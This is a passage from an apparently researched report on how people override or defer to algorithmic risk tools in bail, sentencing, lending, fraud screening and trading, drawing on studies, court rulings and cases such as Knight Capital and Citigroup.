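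Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA did not sort defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. Even a skilled judge with full authority over the bail order can therefore have very little influence on what happens next, which limits what human override can achieve.

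Whether the PSA helped in Utah depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is, because its main effect was to make harsh judges a little more lenient. Where the tool recommended release but the judge had not seen the recommendation, 14 per cent of those given cash bail faced a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8 per cent of those released. The judges may have seen a reason for bail in the file, or the bail itself may have done harm, for instance by causing people to lose their jobs. Imai and colleagues warn that raw percentages like these cannot settle the question.

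### Mercy and old habits in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia, where legislators wanted judges to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges used it. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges relied on the scores less over time, and the public safety gains the designers had expected did not appear.

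The judges consistently departed from the tool by being lenient with young defendants, whom it rated as high risk. Youth is one of the better predictors of reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge can therefore accept the prediction completely and still refuse to act on it, which is not algorithm aversion. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes another pattern in the same data that is harder to defend, in which judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

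Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the algorithm's recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, and sentences would have been shorter. But reoffending would have risen slightly and young people would have received relatively longer sentences, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same scores, which may be too optimistic.

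A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and encouraged them to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed the kind of bail they set quite sharply, but the number of people released from jail rose only a little, presumably in part because some of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and new offences also rose slightly. The change in bail decisions wore off as judges returned to their earlier habits.

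Researchers disagree about the role race played. Pruss cites earlier work finding that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for differing trends between regions. Before the law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than urban and suburban ones to be held in jail before trial. If the whiter rural counties had more room to change, white defendants would benefit more statewide even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Unequal treatment by judges and differences between regions may both have contributed, and the dispute is over how much each did.

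### The judges whose overrides work

None of these studies shows which individual judges override well. Angelova and colleagues come closest. They studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

A judge might override the tool only because she wants fewer people released before trial. The researchers did not want to count that preference as a mistake, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or get arrested. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores and 11 had failed, her choice of whom to release led to two extra failures. The researchers estimated the algorithm's failures by comparing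 strict and lenient judges.

On average, the judges' choices raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those (nearly 70 per cent of all the judges) would have done slightly better by choosing at random whom to override.

The remaining tenth beat the algorithm. These judges resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. But they made better use of facts in each defendant's report that the algorithm did not have, such as homelessness, an address in another state or an official's note that the defendant threatened a witness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings about danger, which predict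 more. In a survey, the stronger judges said they cared more about mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

This fits what happened at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, where workers used information from calls and records to correct wrong scores. But most of the judges also had extra information, and it made their decisions worse.

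A court cannot simply reserve the override for the best tenth of judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The result also comes from one city and seems to conflict with the finding from Dane County, where the algorithm alone did worse than the people. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies measure performance. The Dane County analysis counts the tool's harshness against it, whereas Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so that only the choice of whom to release matters.

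Even without an automated tool, the outcome depends heavily on who is deciding. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules based on a few factors, such as age and earlier warrants, could predict most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. In similar cases, magistrates were consistent with their own decisions 76 per cent of the time but agreed with each other only about 55 per cent of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or under.

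Between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's decisions fitted no simple rule. The researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a data error, charges from outside the county or a personal detail missing from the database. Human override has the most to offer in such cases, but there are not very many of them.

### How judges can resist the machine and still decide badly

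Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that judges show no sign of relying too much on these tools, and they think the fading influence of the Virginia tool should calm fears of automation bias. The effects they found were modest at most. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had serious flaws.

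This is compatible with the finding that most judges' overrides make things worse, because over-reliance is measured by the correction rate and bad overrides by the false override rate. A judge who rejects 18 per cent of recommendations is plainly not rubber-stamping them, but whether she improves decisions depends on which ones she rejects.

Most of the studies measure how much judges' decisions change when they see a tool's output, and a small average change does not show that judges resist the tool when it is wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites more direct evidence from research on sentencing guidelines. Officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the recommended sentence, and judges' sentences moved with the mistaken figure. Judges may follow guidelines more closely than risk scores, because guidelines are older and carry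 more legal weight, but the research shows that a mistaken recommendation can influence them.

An even-handed tool can produce uneven results if judges accept its lenient advice more often for some groups than for others. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that judges in New York City do not follow the recommendations and are not consistent across races. The Dane County trial found no change in racial fairness, though an early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated risky.

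Discretion can also narrow such gaps. Pruss cites a study of the Allegheny hotline in which call workers reduced the disparity between Black and white children that the tool would have produced. Human judgment isn't guaranteed to widen or narrow disparities, so a court has to compare its overrides by group to learn their effect.

### Who takes the blame

When a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, reporters can find her name, but if she jails someone needlessly, the mistake stays hidden. A judge who wants to keep her job, and perhaps win an election, therefore has a reason to lean towards jail regardless of the tool's accuracy.

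Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern. After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change. The researchers interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, but fear of being the next judge in the news would produce the same pattern.

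A recommendation to release can offset that fear by reducing the judge's share of the blame. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's chance of failing at 15 per cent, and thinks a failure would be ten times as bad for her as a needless bail order. Release has an expected harm of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and bail has an expected harm of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so she sets bail. If an official recommendation to release would halve her blame for a failure, the expected harm of release falls to 0.75 and she releases him, even though her prediction has not changed.

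Albright tested this idea in Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk levels before a new policy added recommendations for some defendants in June 2011. Lenient bail rose by about 50 per cent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. The recommendations should not have had this effect if they mattered only as information about risk.

Part of that rise could have come from judges who began considering the risk levels only when the law required it. To estimate how often judges had already been using the levels, Albright examined decisions around the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The jump in decisions there suggested that judges had been using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, she attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in lenient bail for borderline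 cases to the recommendations. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges could recognise them as safe without a score.

Shared blame is a plausible explanation, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendations because they took them as an instruction from the legislature. If judges value protection from blame, it is odd that the effect Stevenson observed wore off. Perhaps they found that the recommendations protected them less than they had hoped.

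People can also take the blame when a largely automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas this person absorbs blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because of automation, lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

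Whether a tool protects its user from blame or exposes her to it probably depends on how public and official its advice is. A judge who follows a recommendation endorsed by the legislature can cite it in her defence, but an officer who accepts a rating from an obscure system, whose maker calls it "only advisory", has nobody to share the blame with. *Loomis* is closer to the second arrangement, because it requires the judge to justify the sentence without the score. That requirement is sound for the defendant, but it leaves a judge who trusts a bad score to answer for it alone.

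Rejecting a tool's recommendation is even riskier. If a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain and he offends, the file contains a written warning that she ignored. Even so, judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of all recommendations to detain, so fear of blame is evidently only one influence among several. Secure, high-status professionals may also feel it less than the Polish counsellors, who had managers to worry about.

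### A tool that judges did not look at

A recommendation can protect a judge from blame only if the judge has noticed it. In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing risk tool that a 2010 law had required. Pruss interviewed 15 judges there, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing what they did. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless".

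The tool originally displayed a detailed risk score, which drew more than a hundred public submissions, most of them hostile and many about racial bias. The commission responded by removing the score before the tool reached the courts. Judges instead saw a small box that contained either "NA" or "Additional Information". The latter meant that the defendant was at either low or high risk and that the judge might want to order a background report.

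But judges already had settled habits about when to order such reports, and nearly half of them did not find the reports helpful. A report could take 60 days or more, during which a low-risk defendant might sit in jail. Several judges did not know where the box was on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county used the tool.

Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain why judges ignored the tool. Some resented it, including one who said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but even judges who were enthusiastic about other risk tools ignored this one. The sample was small, and only 17 per cent of the judges she approached took part. However, those who agreed were probably more interested in the tool than most, and the commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

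When Pennsylvania judges ignored the output, they were hardly overriding it, because they had made no decision about it. A court would be wrong to count each ignored output as evidence of independent human judgment.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Pennsylvania's judges could ignore the tool without having to do anything. Designers can also make one answer harder to give than the other, and designers of police and immigration systems have done so in several ways.

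The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which people officials should consider for enforcement action, such as removal from the country. In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to give a written explanation to reject a recommendation but only had to click a button to accept one. The Home Office said that the tool helped staff to prioritise work and that a person reviewed every recommendation.

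If officials must give reasons only when they reject an automated recommendation, the time this takes limits how many they can reject. If a rejection takes five minutes longer than an acceptance, an official with 60 cases a day and half an hour to spare can reject six of them, or 10 per cent, however many are wrong. The rule also gives managers reasons to inspect for every rejection but no evidence that anybody thought about the acceptances. The British data regulator's guidance tells organisations to be able to provide that evidence.

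Asking for reasons might have stopped some of the careless overrides in the mid-Atlantic city. But asking only when people override the system, and not when they follow it, discourages good and bad overrides alike and does nothing to reduce automation bias.

Since 2007, police in Spain have used the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer answers a set of questions about the case, and the software assigns a risk level, which determines the protection the woman receives, from occasional phone calls to constant guard. Officers can override the software to raise the level but not to lower it.

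This makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is much worse than guarding one who is safe. In practice, officers seldom use the power. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic result in about 95 per cent of cases. Raising the level creates more work for the police station, and an officer who accepts a low rating can use it to justify his decision, at least until something goes wrong.

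The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings had found 55 in which VioGén had rated the victim's risk as negligible or low. Most women in the system have low ratings, so some killings will occur in that group even if the ratings are broadly right. The figure alone therefore does not prove that the ratings were poor or that officers should have overruled them. Judging the officers would require knowing how many of the 55 files contained a warning that a careful reader could have seen. In January 2025 Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, and abolished the lowest rating, so every woman in an active case now gets at least some protection by default, even if officers are no more willing to overrule the system.

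US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a default in the opposite direction, away from release. It had a tool that assessed whether an arrested immigrant was dangerous or likely to abscond, and recommended detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had changed the tool the year before so that it never recommended release. Officers could still release people, but only by departing from the tool or deciding without its support.

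Albright cites a 2024 study by David Hausman that found release rates fell by half after the change. She notes that ICE altered the tool's predictions at the same time, so the loss of the release recommendation may not explain the whole fall. The government's enforcement policy had also become harsher, and officers would have known what their superiors wanted. Still, the result is consistent with the one in Kentucky, where releases rose when judges gained an official recommendation to be lenient.

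In July 2025, ICE went further and told its staff to treat people who had entered the country unlawfully as ineligible for release on bond. Immigrants then challenged the policy in court. For anyone the policy covers, the officer's opinion of the risk makes little difference, whatever the tool recommends.

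## Where a human can step in: credit, fraud controls and trading

An immigration officer has little to override once agency policy has ruled out release. Staff at banks and trading firms can usually disagree with their software, but how much good they can do depends on when they can act. A loan officer can change a decision before the customer hears of it. A fraud investigator often opens the file only after software has frozen the account. Someone watching an automated trading system may only be able to stop it altogether.

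### Overrides on either side of the cut-off

Many lenders refuse applicants who score below a set cut-off. (On most consumer credit scores a high number means a safe borrower, though for the woman with the 8 per cent score it meant a risky one.) According to a credit card manual by the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures American bank deposits, managers choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of more bad loans. At some banks, a person also reviews applications that score within a set band.

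A loan officer can override a credit score by approving an applicant below the cut-off (a *low-side override*) or refusing one above it (a *high-side override*). Suppose 4,000 of a bank's applicants score below the cut-off, 12 per cent of them would default, and the bank breaks even on a group of borrowers if 6 per cent default. If loan officers approve 400 of the 4,000 at random, about 48 will default, twice the break-even number. Low-side overrides make sense only if the officers know something that lets them pick applicants with no more than half the usual risk.

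Lenders log these overrides to compare them with later repayments. High-side overrides are harder to judge because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. Lenders also limit overrides, because frequent ones move losses away from the level managers chose and because discretion gives a prejudiced officer room to treat similar applicants differently.

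The OCC, which regulates America's national banks, asks its examiners in its *Fair Lending* handbook to find out who may override a score and on what criteria, how staff document their decisions, and how many high-side and low-side overrides they made. In an older notice, the OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the problems with banks' use of credit scoring.

### Do loan officers know better?

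Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. A scoring platform recommended a credit limit for each customer, and a randomly chosen half of the companies also got a slider to raise or lower it. Those companies departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payment behaviour improved more than that of the other companies' customers.

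However, the slider reduced credit risk only for very opaque customers, which were private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. It made no detectable difference for other customers. When suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more orders. The experiment is several years old, and there are probably fewer borrowers now about whom a person has more information than the software.

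More recent evidence is mixed. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human and automated assessment of car loans in a randomised experiment. Automated assessment led to 10.2 per cent higher profit and 6.8 per cent lower default rates. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for lenders that automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to staff.

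While that experiment compared people with software, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied people who decide after seeing the software's recommendation, at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company's software decided every application alone. A regulatory cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more, and it refused so many applicants that the company brought in loan officers. The software now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend a decision, an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

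The officers used this power often, and the software had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans they approved in 2024. On average, their changes reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount borrowed, but the median effect was almost zero and they increased profit in 52 per cent of cases. The company wanted to lend to more people, so it may accept the lower average profit. The study covers only approved loans, so it cannot show whether officers also refused good borrowers whom the software would have accepted. For applicants the software would have refused, the profit comparison also depends on an assumption about what the company would otherwise have earned on the money, but a second assumption led to the same conclusions.

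Some overrides were much better than others. Officers added more value when their notes contained facts that are hard to put into a database, such as a borrower's suppliers, support from relatives or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse in several situations:

- when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who had brought in the application
- when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or it was late on a Friday and they had weekly targets to meet
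- when the borrower also had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry they did not know
- at peak hours and in the half-hour before dinner.

In July 2024, the company began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated its officers. Most of the conflicts of interest then did less damage, but complexity and fatigue did more, perhaps because the officers had more to think about. These are correlations, but they suggest that a lender cannot fix bad overrides with incentives alone.

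Showing people the reasons for a recommendation may also help. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an Arizona State University interview, Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an accurate model's recommendation. They did not disagree with the model much more often than other evaluators did, but their overrides were better, mainly because they noticed when the factors seemed inconsistent. They refused fewer sound borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity rose while their threshold barely moved. Written explanations had the opposite effect on members of the public who judged photographs of moles. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse. He gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

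### Earnest: rigid rules and unrecorded discretion

In 2025, the American student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about practices that involved both software and people. The settlement document, *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies.

Until June 2023, Earnest's software automatically refused non-citizens without at least a green card, which gives permanent residence, before they could submit a full application. Nobody therefore assessed whether they could repay. Until September 2017, a model for refinancing student loans also used the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. According to the attorney general, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

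Employees could have corrected some of the model's results. Until 2018, those who assessed applications could in practice override refusals and interest rates, although the written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. An employee might, for example, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

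Earnest had no set way of recording these overrides, so it was very difficult to tell whether they reduced the model's bias or added to it. The attorney general also alleges that the company designed a later model at least partly to reproduce its earlier lending decisions. If so, that model may have repeated employees' inconsistent choices even after employees were no longer free to make them.

The settlement requires Earnest to document every decision that involves human judgment, keep the records for four years and make sure overrides do not break discrimination law. The company must also test its models and automatic refusal rules for fairness every year. Testing the rules is essential because loan officers cannot help applicants whose files never reach them. State cases like this one have become more important since July 2025, when the OCC stopped examining national banks for policies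 that look neutral but put some groups at a disadvantage.

Earnest's refusal letters could also give the wrong reason, which is likely to lead a customer to dispute something that did not cause the refusal. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and Earnest's employees chose these from a drop-down menu. If the real reason was not on the menu, they picked another. When the software failed to generate a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how the model had produced that result.

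### What a refused customer must be told

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such a customer may ask for. A phone company had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as unable to afford it. Yet the information the firm later gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy when she asked for more.

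The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise, easy to understand and clear about which of her personal data the firm used. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

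A firm cannot refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling therefore overrides an Austrian law that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret.

The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The explanation also helps the reviewer, because it tells the customer which new facts to send. If CK knows only that her credit is "insufficient", she can do little more than protest. But if she learns that the firm's records show only eight months at her address, and that she would have passed with two years, she can send a lease that proves she has lived there for three.

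The ruling applies to solely automated decisions, which since *SCHUFA* can include a credit score. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. It lets applicants demand human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay, even if a loan officer makes the decision. That intervention includes a clear explanation, a chance to give their point of view and a review of the decision. For now, this right is more useful to borrowers than the AI Act's postponed duties on credit scoring.

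### When the freeze comes first

Banks often cannot wait for a person to review a suspicious payment, because a thief can move the money on within minutes. Their software may stop the payment or freeze the account first and alert an investigator afterwards.

Because fraud is so rare, most of the customers whom fraud software stops may be innocent. Suppose a bank's software screens 100,000 payments a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. It flags 16 of those, along with only 0.5 per cent of the honest payments, or about 500. These mistaken flags, or *false positives*, outnumber the correct ones by more than 30 to one.

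A human reviewer can do much more good here than when reviewing decisions based on an accurate credit score, because about 97 per cent of the freezes are wrong. Even if releasing a fraudulent payment is 100 times as bad as leaving an honest customer frozen, an investigator improves matters as long as she is more than 3.2 times as likely to release an honest payment as a fraudulent one. The corresponding ratio for Ruth, the imaginary loan reviewer, was ten.

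The difficulty is reviewing the cases in time. If each takes 15 minutes, the bank needs 22 investigators who each spend six hours a day on them. With only 15 investigators, it falls behind by 156 cases a day, and after ten working days a customer whose account has just been frozen will wait more than four days for a review. By the time an investigator reaches the right decision, the customer may have missed a rent payment or failed to pay her staff.

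How much the bank may tell the customer depends on what it suspects. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what information would help the bank decide whether to make the payment. If the payment is for a genuine builder's invoice, one phone call may resolve the matter.

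In money laundering cases, by contrast, UK bank staff may commit a crime under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 if they move money they suspect to be criminal without first reporting it to the National Crime Agency and getting its consent. The agency has seven working days to reply, and if it doesn't, consent is assumed. If it refuses, the bank must hold the money for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 days. An employee who tells the customer about the report can go to prison for up to two years for *tipping off*. American law also forbids banks from telling customers about such reports.

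An investigator's best chance to override the software is therefore before anyone makes a report, when she can examine the account and conclude that nothing is suspicious. Once she suspects money laundering and reports it, she cannot release the money on her own authority. She may still ask routine questions, such as where a deposit came from, but she cannot reveal why she is asking, so the customer may not realise which document would clear him. People who have lost access to their money are therefore the least likely to get the kind of explanation that CK won.

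When a bank wrongly suspects a customer, the customer bears most of the loss. Jayesh Shah and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million, saying they had lost that much because the bank delayed four transfers in 2006 and 2007 while it reported its suspicions. The High Court in London ruled for HSBC in 2012 because its staff had genuinely suspected money laundering. A bank may owe nothing for a mistaken suspicion held in good faith, but regulators can fine it heavily for letting criminal money through. An investigator, like a judge who fears releasing the wrong defendant, therefore has good reason to leave a doubtful freeze in place.

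Lawmakers have tried to limit the harm. A 2023 British law lets banks hold back only the suspect sum while the customer uses the rest of the account. From July 2027, an EU regulation will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses automated processes to turn away a customer or end the relationship. Customers will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, unless the decision concerns a report of suspected money laundering. The regulation does not clearly cover temporary freezes, when people most urgently need a review.

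### Limits and kill switches

A faulty trading system can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first. Regulators therefore require firms to set pre-trade limits, which block orders that are, for example, too large or priced too far from the market. A trader can override a *soft* limit but not a *hard* one. If the limits fail, someone can use a kill switch, which cancels all of the firm's outstanding orders. It cannot reverse completed trades, and staff may hesitate to use it because it also cancels orders that customers want.

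EU rules have required both kinds of control since 2018. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. If a limit blocks an order that a trader still wants to place, the firm may let it through only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked it and a designated person has approved it. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill switch or be able to contact someone who does.

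The equivalent American rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. It does not mention kill switches. Its first large test came in 2012.

### Knight Capital: nobody pulled the plug

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed on American exchanges, lost more than $460 million because of one faulty installation, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012, the firm was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, the firm had moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and it had not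 tested the code since.

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the eighth server filled the same customer orders again and again, turning 212 small orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not linked the limit to anything that would stop the orders, and the monitoring screen neither showed the limits nor raised alerts. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well.

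Knight's staff therefore knew very early that something was wrong, but they did not know why, and nobody had told them to disconnect the system without an explanation. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect it. If the losses built up evenly, they came to about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. A useful rule would require staff to stop the system when losses or positions reach a certain size, even if they do not yet know the cause.

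### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

Citigroup's trading error ten years later began with a human mistake. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, gives a minute-by-minute account. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, creating an order for $444 billion. The trader then checked the total in a field that had lost its price data and was using a price of −1, so it displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

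At 08:56, a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. One warning was that the order exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of the shares, but it did not show the total because market data was missing. Hard limits stopped $248 billion of the order. A second box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

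Further controls blocked or suspended most of the rest, and the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes. At 09:07, the trader noticed an unexpected position on another screen, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts.

Two other teams should have caught the error. One was on leave and had handed its duties to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. That desk phoned colleagues and searched the news to find out why the market was falling, but did not escalate the 284 alerts it received about oversized orders. The other team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

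| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Old code on one server | A number in the wrong field |
| Early warning | 97 e-mails that staff did not act on | 711 warnings in one box |
| Response | Staff looked for the fault while trading continued | The trader overrode the soft warnings |
| Time until the orders stopped | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |
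| Fines | $12 million | £61.6 million from two regulators |
| Main missing controls | An automatic limit for the whole firm, and guidance on when to disconnect | A hard limit on the total value of an order |

At Citigroup, the trader was wrong to override the warnings, which were correct. Hospital staff with alert fatigue make the same mistake, and Citigroup's system encouraged it by letting traders dismiss hundreds of soft warnings with one button. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for the safety of British banks, notes that traders could easily have "clicked through" the warnings. A hard limit on an order's total value would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion.

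A hard limit is useful only at the right level. Citigroup had one for each share, but at $2 billion it let most of the orders through. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 5 per cent. Staff had raised that threshold to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error. In *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*, Lofchie describes an American firm that set its limits too high to be effective and disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. But limits that are too low will block many legitimate orders, and traders will press for exceptions.

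The PRA had repeatedly raised concerns about Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It expects firms to deal with such weaknesses before they cause losses. It also expects them to test how an order passes through connected systems, whereas Citigroup had tested each system separately.

Within 11 days of the error, the firm had set a $4 billion hard limit on the total value of an order in London, cut the limit for each share to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent. These changes should stop another $444 billion order. But if a trader adds one zero to a $58 million order, the total of $580 million is still far below the $4 billion limit, and the firm may again depend on the trader to read a soft warning.

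## Changes to the review process and what trials found

A hard limit like Citigroup's works by taking the decision away from the trader. An organisation that wants to keep human judgment has to help people use it better, for example by hiding the machine's answer for a while or hiring a second reviewer. Researchers have tested some of these changes on more than 100,000 patients but have barely tested others.

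### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses interrupt snap diagnoses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people recruited online who received AI advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first, which they could then revise.

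| | AI's answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow bad advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, the figures imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. That difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing can also make people warier of good advice.

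The three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over making them wait 30 seconds. People found these designs more complex, and those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. A bank that picks software by asking loan officers which version they prefer may therefore get the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

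Later experiments have often failed to find a benefit. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three fictional defendants from witness statements. In the third case, an AI's estimate of guilt contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the estimate, 66 per cent got it right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the estimate and had to confirm or modify it, only 43 per cent answered correctly, against 34 per cent of the other group at the same step. That difference could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that the advantage of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong estimate.

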